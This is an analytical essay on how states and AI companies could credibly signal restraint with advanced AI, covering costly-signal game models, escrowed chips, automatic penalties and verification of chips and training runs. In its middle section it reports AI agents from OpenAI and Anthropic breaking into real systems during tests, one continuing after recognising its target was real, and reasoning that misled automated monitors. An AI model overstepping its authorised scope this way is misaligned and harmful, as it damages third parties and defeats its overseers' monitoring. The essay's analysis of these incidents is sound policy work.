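As evidence, the article cites a *Financial Times* report from June. According to Guo and Li, the newspaper reported that Anthropic was helping the NSA deploy Mythos for offensive cyber operations and had placed engineers inside the agency, but did not establish whether the engineers were assisting with active operations. The mention of China came from one unnamed person close to the matter, who said that Mythos would be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. Guo and Li repeat these reservations,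 but Xiao's conclusion goes well beyond what the report supports.

The *Financial Times* report, if accurate, is good evidence that the NSA wants to use Mythos to enter foreign networks, but much weaker evidence of why. The NSA's hacking unit entered the Chinese hackers' computers to protect American officials, so a better tool for that unit could serve defence, attack or both.

The developers describe their purposes as defensive. OpenAI says that models with advanced hacking abilities should help security teams find and repair weaknesses before attackers reach them. It gives approved defenders access to these abilities through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, while its ordinary products have safeguards against misuse. Such limits make sense both for a developer that wants to keep a dangerous tool away from criminals and for a state that wants to keep a weapon for itself and its friends.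 Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China.

The American government's involvement makes the limits look more political. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that Washington considered limiting foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but decided against it after the company added safeguards. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China is concerned that "security" may become a tool for restricting its technology, according to Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*. Even a Chinese official who fully believed the developers' stated motives could still worry about the NSA.

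The companies could give better evidence by helping to protect software that Chinese people use. In 2026 a few Californian programmers announced that, with AI's help, they had written a worm capable of compromising millions of accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Gulf News quotes a man in Shanghai who thought this might be good, since somebody could now close the hole. If American developers regularly reported such flaws to Chinese companies before announcing them, they would give up access that an aggressor would want to keep. Chinese officials could count the reports, but they still could not see the flaws the NSA had found for itself.

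### Agents that broke in during tests

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems although nobody had told them to attack those organisations. Yet observers usually assume that somebody chose to carry out an intrusion.

| Victim | Intrusion | When the developer identified it | When the victim learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | By 21 July | Noticed it unaided and announced it on 16 July |
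| Three organisations that Claude models entered | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two that Anthropic could reach |
| Targets of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By September |
| Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health scheme | 19 June | By 12 August | By an email of 10 September, which staff saw the next day |

Hugging Face was the only one of these victims known to have noticed the intruder first. Its investigators reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They established that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, identified the data and credentials it had reached, and found that it had apparently not tampered with public models. They could not tell which AI model the agent used or who was running it.

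OpenAI explained the intrusion five days after Hugging Face's announcement. Its models had broken in to find the answers to a test of hacking ability they were taking. Even a very good investigator could hardly have guessed this motive from the damage, because stealing credentials and moving between internal systems over a weekend looks like the work of a spy or a criminal.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from documents that the government released to parliament. OpenAI's researchers had asked an agent to study public spending on medicine. The agent failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by another. It read some of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records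 or kept its access. An intruder preparing an attack might well have begun in the same way, by reading files and checking whether it could write to the server.

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to identify the intrusion and another four to report it. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office did not hear for another nine days. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and criticised both the delay and the way OpenAI had reported it. He ordered a review and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. But Australia is an American ally, and it first heard of the intrusion from OpenAI, which included an explanation. A rival government that had found the test file by itself would have had much less reason to think the intrusion was an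 accident.

Three incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations show how hard it is to establish intent, even with complete records. Claude models had been told to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on a real public site, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) attributed the attacks largely to the models' mistaken belief, at first, that everything they encountered was part of the simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 later recognised that its target was real but carried on, while an internal research model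 stopped when it realised the same about its own target. Anthropic had reached two of the victims by publication, and neither had noticed anything.

In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. The explanation had relied on the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Researchers then reran the model from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was biased in its reasoning towards finishing its task and reckless about the consequences, but found no sign of a goal beyond the exercise. New automated monitors that the company tried on the records afterwards failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident, because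 the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Anthropic had the instructions, a record of every action and the model's written reasoning, and it still revised its account of the model's beliefs within about six weeks. A victim normally has only the traces on its own machines. After these cases, a victim also has to consider that an intrusion may be neither defence nor aggression, because no person intended it. Retaliating against an accident could start a conflict that neither side wanted.

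Accidents become easier to tell from deliberate intrusions over time, but only slowly. Suppose a ministry finds an AI agent in its network and thinks there is a 10% chance that it got there by accident. Suppose the owner of a stray agent has a 60% chance of coming forward within three months, and a deliberate intruder has a 2% chance of arranging a false confession in that time. The probability of an accident then rises to 77% if a company comes forward and falls to about 4% if nobody does. In the first few weeks, when the ministry may have to choose its response, silence is very weak evidence against an accident because the owner of a stray agent may not yet know that it has strayed.

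The accidents also give deliberate intruders a new excuse. A state caught in a foreign network could persuade a company to say that one of the company's agents had escaped from a test. An observer should therefore give more weight to a confession backed by records that others can examine. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, study the records and question Anthropic's staff. A company covering for an intelligence service would have to forge months of records or keep such investigators out.

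## Costly signals of restraint

Promises are much easier to fake than months of records. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term *fakeability* for how hard it is to send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to indicate. Political scientists call statements that require no sacrifice *cheap talk*.

Cheap talk still has some value. Patell and Guest note that a rival dealing with American officials for years can see which goals they keep stressing, and may notice if those goals change. But a rival that fears for its survival will want more than talk. Karl Mueller's strategy of reassurance therefore depends on costly signals, which an aggressor would lose too much by sending.

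A state can prove that it is willing to fight more easily than it can prove that it is peaceful. Yoder (2026) explains why in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. A state that is growing stronger has good reason to behave well until it no longer needs to, so its good behaviour today is weak evidence of its later plans. Peaceful signals also tend to make the sender vulnerable. A country that slows its AI projects to reassure a rival will regret it if the rival is hostile, so even a sincerely peaceful country may hesitate and end up looking like an aggressor. Observers may also struggle to tell why a state made a concession, as with the American chip sales to China.

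### Four kinds of cost

In 1997 James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A state can *sink costs* by spending something it will not get back, or *tie its hands* by arranging to suffer if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that a state incurs a sunk cost immediately and unconditionally, but a tied-hands cost later and only if it breaks its word. The other two combinations of timing and conditionality are *installment costs*, which the state incurs later whatever it does, and *reducible costs*, which it incurs immediately but can recover through its later conduct.

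Most of the AI examples below come from *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The paper applies the four kinds of costly signal to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Traditional example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad | Building large facilities for testing AI models |
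| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public promise | A public commitment to test models before release |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining the base | Years of inspections, or accounts of how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible | Now, with a chance to recover the cost | Bomb shelters, which make a later war less costly | Making models easier to interpret, or depositing chips abroad |

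Companies can send these signals too. Anthropic held back its first Claude model until a competitor had released a similar one, and CSET counts the lost revenue as an installment cost. But outsiders may attribute a delay to other causes, such as an unfinished product. In *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional. It also suggests that a company and its government can be more convincing when their words and actions match.

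Quek ran experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017 to find out which kinds of cost make a threat believable. Participants read that one country had threatened war unless another withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

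| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost was no more convincing than no cost, except when the sender could recover it by keeping its word. Ratings in the first column range from 3.11 to 4.45 although none of those threats cost anything, so the wording must have made some difference, which makes the rows hard to compare. The experiments tested threats, and people may judge promises of restraint differently. Still, the result is a reason to take deposits seriously.

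Politicians also seem to respond to costly signals. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how members of the Israeli parliament judged another country's resolve. The members' general views of foreign policy affected how credible they found a signal more than their military or political experience did. Two ministers in the same cabinet could therefore disagree about whether the same signal is credible.

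### A game of restraint and attack

Patell and Guest adapted Fearon's models to a country that expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI. Country A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. The game has three steps:

1. A chooses a signal with cost *m*.
2. Country B sees the signal and either attacks A or waits.
3. If B waits, A obtains the advantage and either exploits it or refrains.

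An aggressive A gains *V_D* by exploiting its advantage, and a restrained A gains nothing. War costs each side *c*. B loses *V_B* if A exploits the advantage, and *V_B* is larger than *c*, so B would rather fight than be exploited.

| Outcome | A's payoff with a sunk cost | A's payoff with tied hands | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −*c* − *m* | −*c* | −*c* |
| B waits, aggressive A exploits | *V_D* − *m* | *V_D* − *m* | −*V_B* |
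| B waits, restrained A exploits | −*m* | −*m* | −*V_B* |
| B waits, A refrains | −*m* | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that *V_D* is 10 and *c* is 3. If A sinks a cost *m*, it loses *m* whether or not it later exploits its advantage. An aggressive A will therefore still exploit the advantage, because doing so leaves it 10 better off than refraining. The sunk cost could reassure B only if an aggressive A would refuse to incur it. A restrained A gains only peace from sinking the cost, so it will sink at most 3. An aggressive A gains peace and then the 10 as well, so it will sink up to 13 and can match any amount that a restrained A would sink. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

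This applies to spending that doesn't affect A's future power, such as funding an expensive testing centre, but not to A stopping its own dangerous training runs.

With tied hands, by contrast, A incurs the penalty *m* only if it exploits its advantage. If *m* is at least as large as *V_D*, even an aggressive A does better by refraining. Both aggressive and defensive states accept the penalty, B waits, and A leaves B alone. Because both kinds of state accept it, B learns nothing about A's intentions. Being safe from A may be enough for B, but a third country that wants to know what A would do in another dispute, where no penalty applies, is no better informed.

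In the basic game, an aggressive A never reveals itself by refusing the penalty. Refusing brings an attack and a loss of 3, while an aggressor that accepts can always refrain later and lose nothing.

The two kinds of state separate only if the aggressor has something to lose by holding back. Patell and Guest suppose that an aggressive A fears that B will build its own powerful AI if A does not use its advantage in time. Call the aggressor's loss from refraining *r*. It will refuse the penalty if two conditions hold:

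*V_D* ≤ *m* − *c* and *c* ≤ *r*

For instance, suppose *V_D* = 10, *c* = 3, *r* = 4 and *m* = 13. An aggressive A loses 3 if it refuses the penalty and B attacks. If it accepts and then exploits its advantage, it gets 10 − 13 = −3. If it accepts and refrains, it loses 4. A restrained A accepts, refrains and loses nothing. B can now tell the two types apart, but the aggressor is exactly indifferent between refusing the penalty and accepting it then exploiting its advantage, so a slightly larger penalty would make the separation firmer.

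This method reveals A's intent only under narrow conditions, and it is unpleasant because B attacks whenever A turns out to be aggressive. It also requires an aggressive A to fear B more than a restrained A would. A restrained A with the same fear would lose 4 by accepting and 3 by refusing, so it would refuse too, and B would attack a country that had never wanted to harm it. The signal would then separate states by fear instead of aggression, and peaceful states are often afraid in a security dilemma.

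### When power and leaders change

The basic game assumes that the penalty will still matter to A when it comes due. The main reason to doubt this is what Patell and Guest call the *power-shift problem*. A's incentives today are a poor guide to its incentives once it is far more powerful. Other countries can normally punish a broken promise by refusing later deals, but a country that dominates all its rivals may not need them. A financial penalty may also matter less. A trillion dollars is roughly 3% of America's yearly output, but it would be about 0.3% if AI made the economy ten times larger.

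Even an ordinary advantage in power makes promises less believable. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) reports a survey experiment that asked Americans about an imaginary confrontation with China. When the survey described China as more powerful, respondents found its threats more credible but its assurances less so. A record of restraint made the assurances more credible.

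Intentions can also change as a country gains power, which Patell and Guest call the *type-shift problem*. Libya's experience shows why a rival might worry about this. Before dismantling his nuclear programme, Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly sought and received assurances from the United States that it would not press for regime change. The officials who gave those assurances in 2003 may have been sincere. But in 2011, under a different president, the United States joined a military intervention against him, which Cebul and colleagues say arguably broke the assurances.

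Suppose B is certain that A is restrained today but thinks there is a probability *p* that it will have become aggressive by the time it gains the advantage. If B waits, its expected loss is *p* × *V_B*, so it waits only if

*p* ≤ *c* / *V_B*

With *c* = 3 and *V_B* = 20, the limit is 15%. If A's leadership has a 4% chance of turning aggressive each year, the cumulative chance passes that limit after four years, one presidential term. The formula assumes that the new leaders would exploit the advantage, so it applies to reassurance based on knowing A's character. A penalty larger than the new leaders' gain would still restrain them if someone could enforce it.

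### When the rival is unsure

So far B has been certain that A will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest argue that reassurance becomes easier once B has doubts, but they leave those doubts out of their game. A small extension, which is not in their paper, gives an idea of how much difference they make. Suppose B thinks the advantage will materialise with probability *q*. B then does better by waiting as long as

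*P*(aggressive) × *q* × *V_B* < *c*

Here *P*(aggressive) is the probability that A would exploit an advantage if it had one. The table again uses *V_B* = 20 and *c* = 3. In the last column, B starts out 70% sure that A is aggressive. The column gives the share of possible aggressors that a penalty would have to restrain before B was willing to wait.

| Chance that the advantage materialises (*q*) | B waits if *P*(aggressive) is below | Share of aggressors that a penalty must restrain |
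|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 79% |
| 50% | 30% | 57% |
| 25% | 60% | 14% |

A penalty too small to stop most aggressors can therefore still prevent a war, and so can modest evidence about A's character. If B is certain that the advantage will materialise, it needs evidence about 13 times as likely to come from a restrained state as from an aggressive one to lower its suspicion of A from 70% to 15%. If *q* is 25%, evidence 1.6 times as likely is enough for B to wait. If *q* is below 15%, B should wait even if it is certain that A is aggressive.

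The result depends heavily on how much B thinks it could lose. If *V_B* is 100, the threshold at *q* = 25% falls from 60% to 12%. B's doubts may also fade as A's AI improves. If B thinks A is 55% likely to be aggressive, a rise in *q* from 25% to 50% switches B from waiting to attacking, even though A has done nothing new to it. A country that wants to keep its rival calm would therefore have to strengthen its signals of restraint as its technology advances.

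A's problem would be somewhat easier if its lead were temporary. If B expects to catch up in five years, A's promise has to hold for only five years.

### Who would punish a broken promise

The easiest way for a government to bind itself is to make a public promise, which voters and other countries can punish it for breaking. Political scientists call this punishment *audience costs*. Most research on audience costs concerns threats, and there is less evidence on promises of restraint.

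Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, tested whether a country loses credibility when it breaks a commitment to peace. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Some also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All of them then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

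Learning of the broken commitment lowered China's average rating by 0.40 points and the share of people likely to believe China by 18 percentage points. Japan's rating fell by only 0.16 points, and its share of believers fell by 5 percentage points, a drop that was not statistically significant. The penalty was weaker on other measures, and the broken commitment did not make Americans clearly less willing to work with either government.

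If people elsewhere are as lenient towards their allies as these Americans were towards Japan, a broken American promise would do the most damage in countries that already distrust the United States, which are also the countries whose cooperation it needs least. The respondents never had to judge whether a country would keep a promise to protect its reputation, so Takei leaves open whether the risk of losing that reputation makes promises more believable.

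Voters at home may not hold leaders to promises of restraint either. According to Takei, one experiment found that Americans disapprove of a president who enters a conflict after promising to stay out, but a later attempt to replicate it failed. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited.

Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy shows how competition can lead a company to drop a public promise. In the first version, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It replaced the policy on 24 February 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI policy institute GovAI. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new version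 replaced the pledge to pause with more flexible responses. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) described the policy as a voluntary framework and said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company still lost trust. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI laboratories worthless. Anthropic evidently preferred losing trust to the risk of falling behind, at a time when it still depended on customers, employees and regulators. A state with a decisive advantage would depend much less on other people's good opinion.

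The change is poor evidence that Anthropic was insincere when it made the pledge, because a sincere company could also have changed its mind as its competitors advanced. But whether Anthropic had been sincere would hardly matter to a rival that had relied on the pledge.

### Laws and institutions

A government can make a promise harder to break by writing it into law. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could require a president to consult it before launching a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. A president who ignored the law would face a political fight at home as well as criticism abroad.

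Existing law gives presidents wide discretion to use force. Under the War Powers Resolution, they have sometimes used force first, reported to Congress within 48 hours and had 60 days before they had to stop. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. In 2018 the Justice Department argued that strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense, and in 2025 the Trump administration held that it did not need approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites.

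A new law would have to anticipate how AI might be used. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so a similar law might not cover an attack by AI systems that involved no soldiers and ended within hours. The rules on covert action also leave a gap. Presidents normally have to notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances they can tell only eight senior members. They can also delay notice and explain themselves later "in a timely fashion", a phrase the law does not define. Congress could replace it with a deadline.

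Similar rules could cover secret weapons. The Defense Department protects its most sensitive technology in Special Access Programs, and can limit reports on some of these programs to a few people in Congress. Congress could require the usual reports for weapons developed with AI. But Patell and Guest warn that this might alarm rivals by leading them to think the weapons were nearly ready. The government could also appoint officials with a long record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, though later presidents could replace them.

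Foreign governments can read a law for themselves, so it is easier to check than a private assurance. If Congress imposed the law over a president's objections, observers would learn something about Congress but very little about the president. If the president asked for it, that would be better evidence of restraint, because an aggressor would not want the obstacle. No such law has been enacted so far, and bills to reform war powers failed in 2014, 2021 and 2023. Congress could also approve the attack the law was supposed to prevent, so the law would be least useful to a rival that distrusts the whole American political system.

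### Deposits that a state could lose

A country's promise is stronger if an outside party already holds what the country would lose by breaking it. In an *escrow*, two parties give property to a third party, which returns it if they keep their word. Patell and Guest propose that the United States hand over money or other assets, which it would forfeit if it used AI to destroy another country's independence. This would be a reducible cost, which was convincing in Quek's experiments even when it was low. In the game, the deposit works like tied hands, so it has to be worth at least *V_D*.

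The first difficulty is deciding when to return the deposit. If the United States got its money back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break its promise. AI chips might solve this, because the United States could keep a large number of them in a country it did not control and use them remotely for as long as it liked. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

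Third countries could confirm much of such an arrangement, since a large data centre is visible and the host could count the chips. They would also have to judge how independent the host was, because a country that relied on American protection might not dare to act. Chips lose value as faster ones appear, so the United States would have to keep adding new ones. It would also have to keep enough of its computing power abroad for the loss to hurt. A government that regards chips as vital to its security would be reluctant to do that.

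The right size of deposit is hard to set, because a sum that seems enormous today may be trivial to a country with very powerful AI. Patell and Guest consider deposits that grow with the economy, and deposits of things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects. But a government willing to destroy another state seems unlikely to stop because it would lose such objects.

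A dominant United States might also take its deposit back by force. The host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack on anyone, so the United States would have to strike the host and the victim at the same time. This is harder than attacking the victim alone, but a decisive advantage might make it possible.

### Penalties that take effect automatically

If no other country can be relied on to punish a dominant state, a machine might do it. Patell and Guest use the term *automatic degradation* for a system that locks or destroys some of a country's important assets if it detects that the country has launched a first strike. The system might, for example, cut the power to military data centres. The penalty could last for a fixed period or be permanent.

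A close precedent is the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any participant could notify the UN Security Council that another was seriously failing to keep the deal. Unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep the old sanctions lifted, they would return. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's friends on the Council could not stop the sanctions from returning.

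The clause worked only in part. In 2020 the United States tried to use it two years after leaving the deal, and almost every other member of the Council rejected the attempt. France, Germany and Britain triggered the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China called this invalid and refused to recognise them. A penalty described as automatic still depended on governments agreeing who could trigger it and then enforcing it. It was also aimed at a country much weaker than those imposing it, whereas automatic degradation would have to work against the strongest country in the world without anyone's cooperation.

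That country could try to escape by building new AI systems not connected to the mechanism. Patell and Guest reply that replacing the old systems would be expensive, which would deter the country somewhat, though powerful AI might lower the cost. A rival would also need to verify that the mechanism was real and that nobody had disabled it, just as it would need to verify limits built into weapons or AI models.

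The country that accepted the mechanism would worry that an enemy could fake the signs of a first strike to shut down its data centres just before attacking. The mechanism could also be triggered by mistake. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% a year, the chance of at least one in twenty years would be about 18%. A person with the power to cancel the penalty could prevent such accidents, but an aggressive government could use the same power to avoid punishment. Locking the data centres for a month by mistake would be less disastrous than destroying them, but an aggressor might also accept losing them for a month.

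## Verification of limits on AI systems, chips and weapons

A signal of restraint reassures a rival most when the rival can check it. If a country deposits chips abroad, or builds a mechanism that would punish it for a first strike, its rival needs to know that the chips exist and that the mechanism works. *Verification* means using inspections, sensors or technical records to check that a party is keeping to a stated limit. It can establish what a system can do, where it is and how its owner uses it, but not the owner's intent, which observers still have to infer from these facts.

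Verification can make that inference much stronger. In the earlier example of the sabotaged training run, a saboteur that stopped its own comparable runs gave strong evidence of defensive intent only if its rival could confirm the halt. Confirming it would require inspections inside the saboteur's data centres, which states have good reasons to refuse.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

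States could save enormous sums by agreeing to arm less, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle is that inspections can expose a state's military weaknesses. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. Fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state can prove that it is not arming by letting inspectors in. A workable deal has to reveal enough to catch cheating without giving the inspecting state a military advantage worth exploiting. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency–security trade-off*.

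In their model, one state is tempted to arm secretly and another watches it. If neither side discounts the future much, the first state keeps the deal when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, after which everyone knows about it. *τ* is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the deal saves the two sides compared with an arms race or war, *G* is what the new weapons would gain the cheating state, and *k* is the cost of making them. The left side is the most the cheating state can expect to lose when the deal collapses, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

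With invented figures of *λ* = 0.2, *G* = 40, *k* = 1 and *S* = 10, the temptation is 7, and the deal holds only if the other state detects at least 62.5% of attempts. Inspections that detect 70% meet this threshold, unlike spies and satellites that detect 30%. But the other state also learns from inspections how to win a war more easily, so the deal saves less. If *S* falls to 6, the deal fails even when detection is certain, because the cheat can lose at most 6, which is less than the temptation.

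Iraq's conduct in the 1990s shows how this trade-off can mislead observers about intent. Inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. The office that had concealed his weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as proof that it was hiding weapons, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. A government hiding weapons and a government afraid for its survival would both have kept inspectors out of the palaces, so the refusal was weak evidence of either.

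A state can also refuse inspections to hide weakness. Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces between the world wars partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty did not want France to discover the "bareness of the cupboard" and conclude that Britain could not help it against Germany. The same governments were able to limit battleships because spies could watch the shipyards.

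The United States and the Soviet Union found a way round the problem for intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. In the second round of talks they proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor at the exit that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. This led to a treaty in 1987. Many proposals for verifying limits on AI are attempts to build something similar for computation.

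### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither came from a technical expert.

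Science could not settle how many inspections were enough, because the answer depended on how much risk a government would accept. If, hypothetically, 50 tremors a year were ambiguous and one of them was a bomb, three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. Inspecting the most suspicious tremors would improve the odds, but near-certainty would still have required far more than seven inspections. Three could have satisfied a government that thought a small risk of exposure would deter cheating. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

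Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, expects similar disputes over AI. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a certain size, so that neither takes the other by surprise. Each restricts access to its records because it fears what the other might learn from them. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive access, which makes both governments more afraid of spying.

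AI could worsen the risk that monitoring exposes secrets. A long series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, or how reliable a country's computing supply is. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival's future AI could infer from data the rival stores today, so a better monitoring system may make agreement harder.

This loop also makes a government's demands for access hard to interpret. A state that keeps asking for more inspections may sincerely doubt that its rival is complying, want to spy, or hope that the talks fail. In the debates over a nuclear test ban, opponents stressed that a state could muffle an explosion by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. This could work, but only if the geology was suitable and the state could dig the cavity without anyone noticing. Opponents assumed conditions that favoured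 cheating, while supporters stressed the difficulties.

Daley wants monitoring systems to have what he calls *filterability*, meaning that the system would separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state could check what the monitors had collected and kept. He accepts that nobody has shown this to be possible for AI against a hostile state. A better instrument made the missile treaty easier to reach, which suggests that his loop is not inevitable. But inspectors used a sensor at a factory gate to check one fact about a physical object, and facts about a training run are harder to isolate.

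### Ways to check chips and data centres

Two studies published in July 2025 set out how states might verify rules on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks at projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It divides verification into checking that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and ruling out undeclared computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of agreements and makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres.

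| Method | What it can detect | What it may give away | Readiness in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories, from factory to scrapping | Chips missing from declared sites | Where a state keeps its computing power | Feasible with inspections, but older chips are hard to trace |
| Satellite and infrared images | Large data centres | Little that the state could have kept secret | Available, but can miss underground, underwater or scattered sites |
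| Power meters and similar sensors | More computing than the owner declared | When and how hard the site works | Needs research and perhaps millions of sensors |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Work that does not match the declaration | Models and data, if the device is insecure | Disputed: months for simple devices, longer for the strongest |
| Records signed by the chips themselves | Which code and data produced a model | Potentially everything on the chip, if its security fails | Basic features exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
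| Inspections on site | Tampering, hidden rooms, undeclared chips | The layout and weak points of the site | Familiar from nuclear treaties |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Trade and state secrets | Ready soonest, but of unknown reliability |

Records made by the chips would be the most exact evidence. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, and that software could sign a record of the code and data used to make each model. But the state under inspection owns the chips and may try to tamper with them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component made by Intel. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million insecure chips would cost about $120 billion.

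Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both states can examine them and nobody has to redesign the AI chip. In one scheme, network devices would give each piece of data a *cryptographic commitment*, a short code that doesn't reveal the data but would no longer match if the data were changed. The owner would later take the data to a neutral data centre that both states had built and guarded. A program there would confirm that the data matched the code, test the data against the rules and report only whether it passed. This resembles the sensor at the missile factory.

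Inspectors could also repeat random segments of a training run and check whether the results match. If the owner had falsified 5% of the segments, repeating 60 chosen at random would expose at least one false segment about 95% of the time. This assumes that repeating a false segment always exposes it, but Baker and colleagues warn that a skilled cheat might construct data and code to pass the test.

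The two studies disagree about how soon such devices could be ready. Harack and colleagues think states might design and install some of them within several months. Baker and colleagues think that capturing all the traffic between chips would require new versions of hardware that is often proprietary or packaged with the chips. The studies also disagree about how far to rely on human testimony. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers and interviews as complete methods of verification, since a violation would involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, for example, credits 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini credits 1,254. Harack and colleagues consider such testimony too unreliable to be the only means of verifying an agreement. Their caution looks wiser as AI agents take over more of the engineering, because a government could then run a secret project with a small, carefully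 vetted staff.

Proving that no secret project exists is harder than checking a declared one. Harack and colleagues suggest starting from the finite supply of chips, since the more chips inspectors account for, the smaller any hidden project must be. But if a country has received a million chips and inspectors have located 950,000, the remaining 50,000 could run a project far above Baker and colleagues' threshold of thousands of chips. The country may also have smuggled in or made others. As algorithms improve, the number of missing chips that inspectors can tolerate shrinks.

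A complete inventory would also show a saboteur where to strike. Harack and colleagues therefore explore data centres in movable containers, which would report on their computing without revealing their location. This might satisfy an army that wants to hide its chips, but a rival would have to trust the monitoring equipment more.

Harack and colleagues judged that in 2025 states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expected verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after such an effort. These weapons move around and serve sensitive purposes, so it is hard to design inspections that their owners would accept. Vaynman and Volpe placed AI in their dead zone for arms control because its military uses are hard to distinguish from its many civilian ones.

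### What an alarm would mean

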